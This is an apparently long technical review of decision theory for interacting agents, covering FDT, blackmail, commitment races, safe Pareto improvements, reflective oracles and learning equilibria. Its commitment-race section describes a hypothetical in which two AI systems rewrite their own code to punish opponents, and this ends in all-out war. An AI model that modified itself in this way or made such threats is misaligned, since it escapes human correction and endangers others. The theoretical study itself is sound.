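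| | Other demands | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert without armies, there is no war and each gets 1. The parliaments can therefore tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to bargain as if each country would still get −3 when both demand the desert. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The representatives face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that when both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

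Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because no player can end up worse off, however the representatives would have played. The parliaments don't have to predict the outcome or agree on what is fair. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, for example, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the change raises the average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If one representative always demands and the other always refrains, the change makes no difference.

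The argument assumes that the representatives never choose strictly dominated actions, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the units of utility. The second assumption seems safe for a single FDT agent, since changing the units of V doesn't change which action equation (4) selects. For several FDT agents, the dependence between them also has to stay the same, so two representatives who would have reasoned alike about the original game must still reason alike about the new one.

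Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method with "token games", in which the players choose symbolic moves after committing to act on the result in an agreed way. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver -9. One driver has an extra, strictly dominated action that would give the other 8. By using this action and making payments to each other, the players can replace every payoff v with v/2 + 2.5. A crash then gives each driver -2 instead of -9. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves still gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1. They also show that if the players can make contracts with an outside party, an improvement of this kind exists in nearly every game whose payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

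These methods deliberately keep the structure of the original game, including its equilibria. The token game makes a mistake less harmful, but the two outcomes of Chicken in which only one driver gives way are still equilibria, so the drivers have just as much trouble choosing between them as before.

Several improvements may be available, so players may also disagree about which to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer with programs that renegotiate. The programs first work out what would happen by default. If the result is inefficient, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, an agreed procedure picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, and otherwise the default stands.

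DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will be willing to use a program of this kind that secures at least that player's worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. The proof works because the outcomes each player adds never raise the other's payoff above this minimum, so the other has no incentive to respond by demanding more. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so each principal is sure of at least 1, which they can get by meeting in slot 3. They also show that the guarantee can't be higher in general.

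For Ann and Bob, the efficient outcomes range from (50, 50) to (100, 0). Ann's lowest payoff among them is 50 and Bob's is 0, so the guarantee is (50, 0). If their demands are incompatible, Ann gets at least what she would have got by accepting Bob's rule, while Bob may get nothing. Neither does worse than at (0, 0), but only Ann is guaranteed to do better.

The theorem assumes that each player is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and that each prefers to renegotiate when its expected payoff is the same either way. It also assumes that the players submit their programs independently, which is the assumption that FDT calls into question. Without renegotiation, Ann should insist on 66.7 only if Bob is at least 75% likely to give way. If she knows she will still get 50 if they collide, she can insist regardless of what she expects him to do. If Bob is an FDT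 agent and his willingness to renegotiate would lead Ann to insist, he has to count that against being willing. If he would otherwise have got 50, becoming willing could leave him with 33.3 if he gives way, or with nothing if he doesn't.

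## Do FDT agents avoid threats and commitment races?

FDT agents can resist threats that work on followers of causal and evidential decision theory. They refuse to pay, so anyone who can predict this and wants to be paid has no reason to threaten them. But this argument assumes that the threatener responds to the victim's policy. A threatener who also follows FDT may try to make the victim respond to her policy instead.

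### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. The blackmailer predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

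Causal and evidential decision theorists pay when the blackmail letter arrives, since they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this and so sends them the letter. They would have preferred to commit in advance to refusing.

An FDT agent compares what its decision function could output in response to the letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she never runs it and the agent loses nothing. So the agent refuses, for the same reason that it leaves the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem.

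The blackmailer may also wrongly expect a refuser to pay, with some probability ε. Refusing then costs ε × $1,000,000 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment as long as ε is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, for example, refusing costs $900. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110, so they probably meant 0.11%. An agent that receives a mistaken letter still refuses, and loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is odd, but defend it because the policy does better on average.

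FDT agents also resist a trick that works on evidential decision theorists. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Given the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, a homeowner with a policy of refusing loses $10,000 on average, and one with a policy of paying loses $10,990. The FDT agent refuses, so we can't assume it is as easy to extort as an evidential decision theorist.

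### When the blackmailer follows FDT too

In mechanical blackmail, only the victim chooses a policy by considering how the other side will respond. An FDT blackmailer would also choose her policy this way. Suppose she can either threaten only people who will pay or threaten people whether or not they will pay. The table gives the results in dollars, with her payoff first.

| | Victim refuses | Victim pays |
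|---|---|---|
| **Threaten only those who will pay** | 0, 0 | 1,000, −1,000 |
| **Threaten regardless** | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 1,000, −1,000 |

If the blackmailer responds to the victim's policy, the victim should refuse to pay, and the blackmailer then makes no threat. If the victim responds to the blackmailer's policy, the blackmailer should threaten regardless, because the victim's best response is to pay. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and either can be a fixed point of FDT policies, depending on who really responds to whom. If each side wrongly expects the other to respond to its policy, the blackmailer threatens, the victim refuses, and each loses $1,000,000. Equation (4) doesn't determine who yields, because it takes the arrows between the two policies as given.

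Against any fixed policy of the victim's, the blackmailer earns no more by threatening regardless of whether the victim will pay than by threatening only when the victim will pay. This gives the victim one advantage, since the blackmailer gains from threatening regardless only if it changes what the victim does. She also needs to be very confident that the victim will pay. If the victim refuses with probability r, threatening regardless has an expected value of 1,000(1 − r) − 1,000,000r, which is positive only when r is below about 0.1%.

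But the victim's best policy is just as sensitive to a small minority of committed blackmailers. With these stakes, if more than 0.1% of blackmailers threaten regardless of the victim's policy, always refusing leaves the victim worse off on average than always paying.

Chicken works in a similar way. With the earlier payoffs, a driver who commits to going straight gets 7 if the other responds by swerving, but both get 0 if both commit. Suppose that if neither commits, both swerve and get 6 each. The choice between committing and responding then has the same payoffs as Chicken, so the drivers still face the same game when they choose policies instead of actions. Committing is better for a driver who thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to respond. Exact copies avoid the problem because neither can commit without the other committing too.

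### Racing to commit

Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that this difficulty is built into UDT. An updateless agent has an advantage over an agent that learns its policy and responds optimally to it. Two updateless agents, however, face a simultaneous-move game, as they did when bargaining. Agents that follow other theories also face such games, but they can use their experience of how others behave, while an updateless agent has to rely on its prior beliefs.

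Such an agent wants the option of moving first in every game. When two of them meet, they enter a commitment race, in which each tries to fix its policy before learning the other's. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a policy that covers everything the other agent might do takes more thought than choosing a single action. But the policy influences the other agent only if that agent can predict it, which favours policies that are simple and quick to choose.

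Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the race among what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice created the options they face. He calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do.

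Which commitment counts as first depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If one driver will commit tomorrow, and another predicts this today and decides to swerve, tomorrow's commitment counts as first.

FDT agents give in to threats less readily than Kokotajlo's consequentialists, as the mechanical blackmail problem shows. But an FDT agent still gives in to another agent's commitment if, in its graph, that commitment doesn't depend on the FDT agent's policy. It therefore has a reason to fix its own policy before it learns of any such commitment.

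Agents in a commitment race risk committing before they have thought enough. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, then each modifies itself to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war. When Ann and Bob disagreed over these two rules, they lost only the gains from an agreement, but a commitment to punish can leave both sides far worse off than if they had never met.

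Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents would have a reason to commit early even if they foresaw the problem with commitment races. He compares the race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and each can end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both gain if the game goes on, but each wants to end it just before the other does. Similarly, agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others.

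Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself much more easily than a person, by changing its own code, and that it might care less about its reputation. He also points out that people do make brutal threats and fight, especially where no authority can stop them. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify more work on them. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

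### Can a weaker reasoner bully a stronger one?

In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, extra computing power can hurt an agent. Commenters on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* discuss whether it also makes an agent easier to bully. One suggested using superhuman computing power only to do philosophy, including looking for flaws in decision theories, until the results justify using it for something else. Otherwise, a flaw might be exploited by other agents.

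A second commenter replied that thinking more does not make an agent exploitable. In Chicken, a UDT agent swerves for a madman who would never swerve. But suppose a clever opponent turns himself into a madman because he expects the UDT agent to swerve. His decision depends on what the UDT agent would do, so if it would crash into him, he has no reason to become a madman.

The first commenter answered that this requires logical updatelessness, since the agent must not treat the results of its own calculations as settled. To make the claim precise, the second commenter described a version of the proof-based UDT agent, which takes the action for which it can prove the highest guaranteed payoff. In Chicken, swerving guarantees at least 2. Going straight guarantees 7 if the agent can prove that the other driver will swerve, and nothing otherwise. So the agent swerves unless it finds such a proof.

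The first commenter's counterexample was the case mentioned earlier, in which a human goes straight and beats a far more powerful version of this agent, getting 7 while the agent gets 2.

The second commenter conceded the point. Someone who assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent can predict this agent better than it can predict itself, because the agent can't prove that assumption. An opponent can also beat the agent by checking how it treats a madman and going straight if it would swerve for one. The commenter asked whether any strategy could beat the agent without using either of these methods and still swerve against a copy of itself.

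A logically updateless agent could avoid being bullied in this way. It would ask what the human would have done if the agent's policy had been to go straight against anyone who reasons like that. A human who could predict this policy would swerve. But the policy leads to a crash if the human has committed to going straight or can't predict the agent well enough.

As a compromise, Demski suggests being updateless about observations but not about logic. Such an agent can think for longer and still use what it works out, so it has less reason to rush. It still refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail if it believes the blackmailer is responding to its policy. But it pays if it calculates that she would threaten it regardless, so she gains by making herself someone who would. Demski is also uncomfortable with treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently, because he doubts that they can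 be cleanly separated.

### Making commitments unprofitable

One reply to the problem is that sound agents don't reward commitments made to exploit them. They could avoid rewarding them by following Yudkowsky's rule of accepting unfair demands just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose a driver in Chicken considers 6 each fair and meets someone who has committed to going straight. If she swerves with a probability just under 6/7, the other driver averages slightly less than 6 and would have done better not to commit. She averages about 1.7, less than the 2 she would get by always swerving.

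The rule makes an even bigger difference in the blackmail case. A victim can make threats unprofitable by refusing slightly more than 0.1% of the time. If someone threatens him anyway, he loses about $2,000 on average, while a victim who always refuses loses $1,000,000. This works only if the blackmailer cannot predict the random draw that decides whether he refuses. Otherwise, she will threaten him only when he is going to pay.

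This rule is also much milder than the policies in Kokotajlo's example. It removes the profit from a demand but adds no further punishment, so two agents with different ideas of fairness lose less when they meet.

The rule deters people who take it into account before they commit, but not someone who has already committed or who expects enough of the other agents to give in. Such a person may still be rational, because committing may have been the best policy given her prior beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same argument to defend an FDT agent that receives a mistaken blackmail letter and loses $1,000,000 by refusing to pay.

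### Staying open to new considerations

Agents could also make commitments that allow for things they haven't thought of yet. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility after choosing a policy. This differs from ordinary learning because she had never assigned the possibility any probability. An open-minded agent works out what prior she should have had if she had thought of the possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior, as far as her earlier actions still allow.

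In one version of Chicken, a predictor moves first and Alice sees the move. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will go straight regardless. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight. If Alice assigns a prior probability of p to the predictor being crazy, always going straight has an expected payoff of −10p. Swerving whenever the predictor goes straight has a payoff of −1, since a normal predictor will then go straight too. So Alice should be willing to swerve if p is above 1/10.

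Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go straight regardless, and is surprised to see the predictor go straight. This makes her consider that it might be crazy. If she decides that she should have given this a prior probability of 1/2, her original policy was worth −5, so she changes it and swerves. If she decides on 5%, the policy was worth −0.5, and she keeps going straight.

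A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If it foresees that going straight will make her think of the crazy type and swerve, it goes straight, and she gets −1 instead of 0. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising it would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into every crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and optimal by the prior it now thinks it should have had. They prefer the optimal policy, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

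A commenter on *open minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that Alice gives up no expected value by the priors she now endorses. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports the approach.

This seems a good way to correct a hasty commitment, but it doesn't remove the reason for making one. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if others respond differently to the two kinds of agent. For instance, a fixed policy may be easier to simulate and therefore more effective as a commitment. An agent that adopted one for this reason would be back in the commitment race.

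### Choosing a policy together

The race would also end if updateless agents chose a joint policy, with each agent working out the best combination for everyone and playing its part. In Chicken, both drivers would swerve. In games where two agents can't both have their favourite outcome, they could agree to toss a coin.

For this to work, the agents must rank joint policies in the same way, which brings back the problem of rival fairness rules. They also need similar prior beliefs. Demski compares updateless choice to moral theories in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. One agent can reasonably assume that it shares a prior with itself in other situations. But several agents may have different priors, and so choose from behind different veils. They can't compare priors without looking beyond their own veils at what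 the others are likely to do, which an agent in a commitment race tries to avoid.

None of these replies works for all prior beliefs. Every agent must decide how much its policy should depend on what it learns about others. Greater dependence helps the agent avoid a crash but makes it easier for others to control. An updateless agent can learn something without acting on it, so it doesn't need to avoid information. But it has to decide from its prior when to act on what it learns, and agents with different priors may make incompatible decisions.

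*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days, the post carried a notice that this argument might have a fatal flaw. The revised post claims only that, if both sides race and their commitments conflict slightly, the proposed solution might still stop the conflict from growing into a disaster.

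Safe Pareto improvements have a similar aim, since they make a clash less harmful without settling who should yield. The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda on such improvements links to *The Commitment Races problem*. These methods could help even agents that never agree on a fair outcome, but only if the agents' earlier commitments don't rule them out.

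## Can agents learn or evolve their way to such an equilibrium?

An equilibrium describes agents whose expectations about one another are already correct, but it doesn't explain how they became correct. Ann and Bob could both end up with nothing from their bargaining, without either reasoning badly, because each expected the other to give way. An FDT agent's expectations include what the others would have done if its own function had given a different output.

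Exact copies can work out which equilibrium they are in from what they know about themselves, but agents that differ need some process to align their expectations. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that ordinary game theory has the same gap, because Nash equilibrium assumes that players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, even when the game has several.

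### Repeated play in the imagination

Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium have them play the game many times. Demski explains that the repetition can be real or imagined by the players, and that game theorists call the imagined kind fictitious play. He finds something absurd in using repeated play to learn how to act in a game that happens once, a problem he credits Yoav Shoham and colleagues with raising. Repetition changes the game, because players can punish in later rounds what others did in earlier ones. Demski accepts this, since in his view agents that reason about each other are in effect playing a repeated game, with all its extra opportunities for cooperation.

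His best example is FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will. A standard way to calculate what such programs do is to work through imaginary rounds. In each round, "there is a proof of φ" counts as true if φ was true in every earlier round. The programs' real actions are the ones they settle on.

| Round | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot |
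|---|---|---|
| First | Both cooperate | FairBot cooperates, DefectBot defects |
| Second | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| All later rounds | Both cooperate | Both defect |

The first round has no earlier rounds, so every sentence counts as proved and FairBot cooperates. It then keeps cooperating until the other program defects, after which it defects forever. In repeated games, this strategy is called Grim Trigger.

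The same method explains why PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system to test how the other program treats DefectBot. In the first round, everything counts as proved, so even FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with DefectBot and would fail a test that covered that round. Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent amounts to ignoring the first round, so both pass.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Suppose two players choose between Grim Trigger and always defecting for ten real rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 per round. Their total payoffs are as follows.

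| | Other plays Grim Trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim Trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Always defect** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, so the players face a stag hunt. Grim Trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that the other will use it, but two players who both think the chance is lower will defect throughout. Demski similarly says that, in general, imagined repetition turns the problem of cooperating into the problem of avoiding bad equilibria. The folk theorem for repeated games implies that there can be a great many bad equilibria.

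Demski concludes that selecting an equilibrium requires learning, and that even agents who rely on proofs are running simple learning algorithms on imagined experience. This is awkward for updateless agents, which try to choose before they learn anything. As one response, he considers having agents learn which updateless policies work instead of trusting a fixed prior. People's priors are roughly alike because they have dealt with the same world for a long time, so views that agents construct carefully from experience might also match. He says it is unclear whether this would help agents coordinate.

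The argument is about UDT, but it applies equally to an FDT agent, whose beliefs P include beliefs about what other programs output. It is strongest for programs like FairBot, where the rounds are part of an exact calculation. Agents with uncertain expectations react to a statistical summary of past cases, so for them the comparison with a repeated game is looser. Demski calls the argument "far from a proof of anything".

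### The grain of truth

If agents have to learn about one another, the natural model is a Bayesian agent. It starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and shifts its belief towards the ones that predict well. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if the true hypothesis is on the list with any positive probability, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. This holds even if the world keeps changing, for example because the other agents are learning too. If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of w, the agent's expected total prediction loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long it keeps predicting. A prior probability of 1 in 1,024 therefore limits this loss to 10 bits.

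Kalai and Lehrer applied this to games in 1993. They said a player has a "grain of truth" if it gives the truth positive probability. As Meulemans and colleagues recount, Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth and always chooses its best response. These players have to see every action and know their own payoffs. They also treat one another's current choices as independent of their own, so if they care only about the current round, they learn to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even against a twin.

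The condition is also hard to meet. Suppose Alice considers every policy that takes at most an hour to run. Finding her best response means working through all of them, which takes much longer than an hour. If Bob's list has the same limit, Alice's policy isn't on it. Bob could add her policy, but this would change his own best response, which might no longer be on Alice's list. If Alice then added Bob's new policy, her best response could change again. Nachbar (1997) and others showed how hard it is to meet the condition with a large list of hypotheses.

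Even AIXI, a theoretical ideal reasoner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, isn't guaranteed to learn to predict another AIXI. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour can't be approximated this way, so the environments it considers don't include one that contains a second AIXI.

What the agents need is a list that already contains the agents that reason with it.

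### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way to build such a list using a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. An ordinary halting oracle only handles programs that can't consult it. Each question is whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p, no if it is lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

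The random answers prevent contradictions. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The oracle can be consistent only by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the only case where the oracle may answer randomly.

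In a game, the same freedom lets the oracle produce mixed strategies. Take Chicken with the payoffs used earlier (7, 6, 2 and 0), where a driver does better to go straight if the other swerves more than two thirds of the time. Suppose Row's program asks the oracle whether Column swerves with probability greater than 2/3, goes straight if the answer is yes, and swerves otherwise. Column's program asks the same about Row. Three sets of answers are consistent:

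- The oracle tells Row yes and Column no. Row goes straight and Column swerves.
- The oracle tells Row no and Column yes. Row swerves and Column goes straight.
- The oracle tells each of them no two thirds of the time, at random. Both swerve with probability 2/3.

These are the three Nash equilibria of the game. All three oracles satisfy the definition, so choosing an oracle means choosing an equilibrium. If Row used the first oracle and Column the second, both would go straight and crash. The post *Infra-Bayesian haggling* objects to reflective oracles because they require every agent to make the same arbitrary choice from an enormous number of possibilities.

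The three outcomes don't include mutual swerving, which gives exact copies 6 each. The programs in this example predict the other driver's move and treat it as fixed. A reflective oracle lets agents make consistent predictions about one another, but to follow FDT, a program must also work out what would happen if its own function gave a different output.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to give agents like AIXI a grain of truth about one another. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can keep revising its guess at each of the oracle's answers and eventually settle on the right one. But there may be no way to tell when it has settled, so an agent with a deadline can't rely on its current guess.

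### What embedded agents learn

The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues study are also Bayesian, with hypotheses about whole universes that include the agents. Unlike ordinary Bayesian agents, they update these beliefs on their own actions as well as their observations.

Meulemans and colleagues show how this can lead to cooperation with an example that needs no oracle. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The agents don't know that they are identical, so each assigns a prior probability of α to the other being its copy and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool.

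Cooperating gains 1 if the other player is a copy, while defecting gains 1 if it isn't. So an agent cooperates when it thinks the chance of a copy is above 1/2. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy from the pool defects in each of the first k rounds against a player who also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other player is a copy are

α : (1 − α)mₖ

The odds rise with every matching round, because a copy needs only one policy that defects k times, while independent players need two.

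Suppose that 5% of the pool always defects, and that half of the remaining policies drop out with each round of mutual defection. If α is 10%, the agents reach a probability of 40% after three rounds and just over 50% after four, so they defect four times and then cooperate forever. If α is 4%, the probability never gets above about 45%, and they defect forever. Both results are equilibria as Meulemans and colleagues define them, so the prior alone determines whether the agents learn to cooperate.

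If the other player were DefectBot, an agent with α at 10% would also cooperate in the fifth round, getting 0 instead of 1. The mismatch would refute the copy hypothesis, so the agent would defect from then on, having lost only one point by testing it.

The general theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees all the actions and knows its own payoffs. It makes three further assumptions:

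- Each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the real universe, including its own policy.
- Each agent gives every possible history some positive probability, so it can always work out what an action would indicate.
- Each agent always follows the best policy according to its beliefs, planning over the whole infinite future.

Then for any small ε there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its own beliefs, and its predictions of what actually happens are within ε of the truth. If all the agents also start with exactly the same beliefs over universes, their play comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium, where beliefs about untaken actions have a common source.

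The theorem still allows false beliefs about actions that an agent never takes, so it doesn't guarantee that FDT agents will have an accurate graph. The problem is much worse when agents don't see everything or don't know how their actions affect their payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that *any* combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that changing its behaviour would lead to disaster, so it never changes and never learns otherwise. Curiosity about the world isn't always enough to overcome such beliefs, and Meulemans and colleagues leave better methods of exploration for future work.

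The agents also reason evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues set FDT aside in a footnote because they consider it hard to formalise for sequences of decisions and less closely related to current AI prediction models. In the example above, an FDT agent could reach the same decisions as long as "copy" meant that the other player was running the same function, not just that the two had been taught alike, as Alice and Beth were.

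### A prior over every computable universe

The theorem assumes a grain of truth, so Meulemans and colleagues also construct a prior that has one. It covers every computable universe and also universes that contain agents using this same prior. If the shortest program that specifies a universe is K bits long, the universe gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler universes get more weight.

Such a prior gives a large initial advantage to the hypothesis that the other player is a copy. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, two unrelated agents of similar complexity take about 2,000, while two identical agents take little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree, so agents that start with it don't treat their own choices as independent of everyone else's.

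To include agents that use the prior, the construction needs an oracle that can answer questions about itself. Meulemans and colleagues offer two versions. The first uses a reflective oracle, which lets agents have different priors and plan over an infinite future. Its drawback is that when a program might never halt, the oracle can assign the probability that it doesn't halt to either output, 0 or 1, in a way that doesn't depend on how simple the program is.

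The second version is new, and they call it a *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about the predictions of the whole weighted mixture of universes. This is cleaner because programs that never halt contribute nothing, but all the agents must share a single prior. They can also consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can't plan over an infinite future. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents with a finite planning horizon still approach a similar equilibrium if that horizon grows without limit and their errors shrink to zero. They prove that the inductor exists, but not that it is unique for a given prior. If there are several, the agents must again share an arbitrary choice of one.

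Other researchers studied related agents at the same time. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined an agent that predicts its actions and observations together, using the same kind of hypotheses as AIXI. Its behaviour falls outside its own list of hypotheses, and it fails to learn from certain sequences that no program can compute. Wyeth and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for an agent that predicts its own policy separately from its environment. They call a quantity estimable if a program with the oracle can calculate it to any desired accuracy, even though some of the oracle's answers are random. Agents built this way can consistently predict one another, but only because they all have an oracle that no ordinary program can fully replace.

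### Haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which develops an idea of Vanessa Kosoy's, tries to avoid the grain-of-truth problem by letting agents use incomplete hypotheses. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. An agent therefore doesn't need a complete model of another agent as complex as itself. It only needs a hypothesis that is true of the features it describes. The agent then judges each policy by the worst outcome the hypothesis allows.

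In the post, each hypothesis is a small machine with a finite number of states. For each state and action, it lists what the other players might do next. "My opponent copies my last move" is one such hypothesis. Another, which every agent includes, says that anything can happen. Nothing can refute it, so the agents never run out of hypotheses. Every agent then follows the same procedure:

1. Discard all the hypotheses that experience has refuted.
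2. Among those that remain, keep the ones that promise the highest payoff.
3. Pick one of these at random, according to the prior.
4. Work out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. Follow this policy until something refutes the hypothesis, then return to step 1.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most attractive hypothesis is that the other player will cooperate whatever happens. Both players therefore start by defecting, which shows each of them that the hypothesis is false. Each then tries hypotheses with slightly lower payoffs, such as one where it can defect while the other cooperates every second round, and both cooperate in between, for an average of 4. If both demand 4, at least one will get less, because their combined payoff is never more than 6 per round. The players keep lowering their demands until they are compatible.

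The players' priors determine where their demands meet. Two similar players will probably lower their demands at about the same rate and end up near 3 each. If one has somewhat fewer ambitious hypotheses, she runs out of them first and settles for less, while the other keeps exploiting her some of the time. If her prior is very different, she may fall back on the hypothesis that anything can happen. She can then guarantee herself at most 1, by always defecting, and the other player's best response is to defect too.

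Besides making compatible demands, the players have to start cooperating at the same time. The post suggests that they could do this with "password" hypotheses, which have the form "if I play this particular sequence of moves, the others will then cooperate for as long as I do." Each player tries one password after another. If both happen to finish a password in the same round, both begin to cooperate, and neither ever sees its hypothesis refuted. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, the chance of failing fifty times in a row is about 0.5%, provided the players have that many passwords left.

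This trial and error would be dangerous against Grim Trigger, which would respond to the opening defection by defecting forever. The post therefore assumes that an agent can always recover from its mistakes under each of its hypotheses, which is a strong assumption when opponents have memories.

The post proves two results about a single agent. The first is that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the payoff that hypothesis guarantees. The second extends this to an infinite set of hypotheses by letting the agent consider more of them as it becomes more patient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only hypothesis sure to be true is that anything can happen, so the results guarantee each player only a payoff of at least 1, the same as mutual defection.

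The post's claims about cooperation are conjectures. In games where one outcome is best for everyone, the players should find it with a probability that approaches 1 as their hypotheses become more complex, as long as they have enough passwords of sufficiently varied lengths. In two-player games generally, the outcome should be either nearly Pareto-optimal or one where a player gets only the minimum she can guarantee. Kosoy, who supervised the work, calls the argument informal in her review of the post and writes that there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present".

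With three or more players, even the informal argument gives weaker results. Two players whose demands are compatible can lock in their agreement, leaving the third to do as well as it can given that agreement. In one of the post's examples, Alice and Bob settle on demands they can secure together, and bargaining ends even though a better outcome was available.

Haggling offers an answer to equilibrium selection. Two friends who prefer different pubs would end up dividing their evenings between the two. If the agents' priors favour simple hypotheses, they are more likely to settle on simple outcomes, much as people settle on Schelling points. But the player who is slower to lower its demands gets a larger share. Designers would therefore have a reason to give their agents greedier priors, which could start another commitment race. If two designers both did this, their agents would haggle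 for longer or miss each other's passwords.

According to the post, infra-Bayesian agents learn to act as FDT recommends in most problems like Newcomb's. But in haggling, the players influence each other causally through their moves in earlier rounds, so nothing here shows that they would cooperate in a one-shot game. Kosoy hopes that a future theory will cover one-shot games between agents that can read each other's source code. Another open case is a population where everyone meets a new opponent each round, because no two players have a chance to lock in an agreement.

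### Evolution

In a population, selection can take the place of learning, because agents that do well become more common whether or not they understand why. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses selection to put FDT into direct competition with other decision theories. Topper argues that we should judge the theories by how effectively they maximise expected utility rather than by which makes the most metaphysical sense, and reports that FDT also does well in classical game theory problems.

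Selection in a population, however, favours agents that get more than their rivals, whereas an agent following Equation (4) tries to get the highest payoff it can. A simple model shows how much these two standards can differ. Suppose a fraction f of a large population follows FDT and runs the same function, while everyone else follows causal decision theory and always defects. Agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

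If FDT agents can recognise one another perfectly, they cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. Their average payoff is 1 + 2f, where f is their share of the population, while the others get 1, so FDT spreads however rare it is at first.

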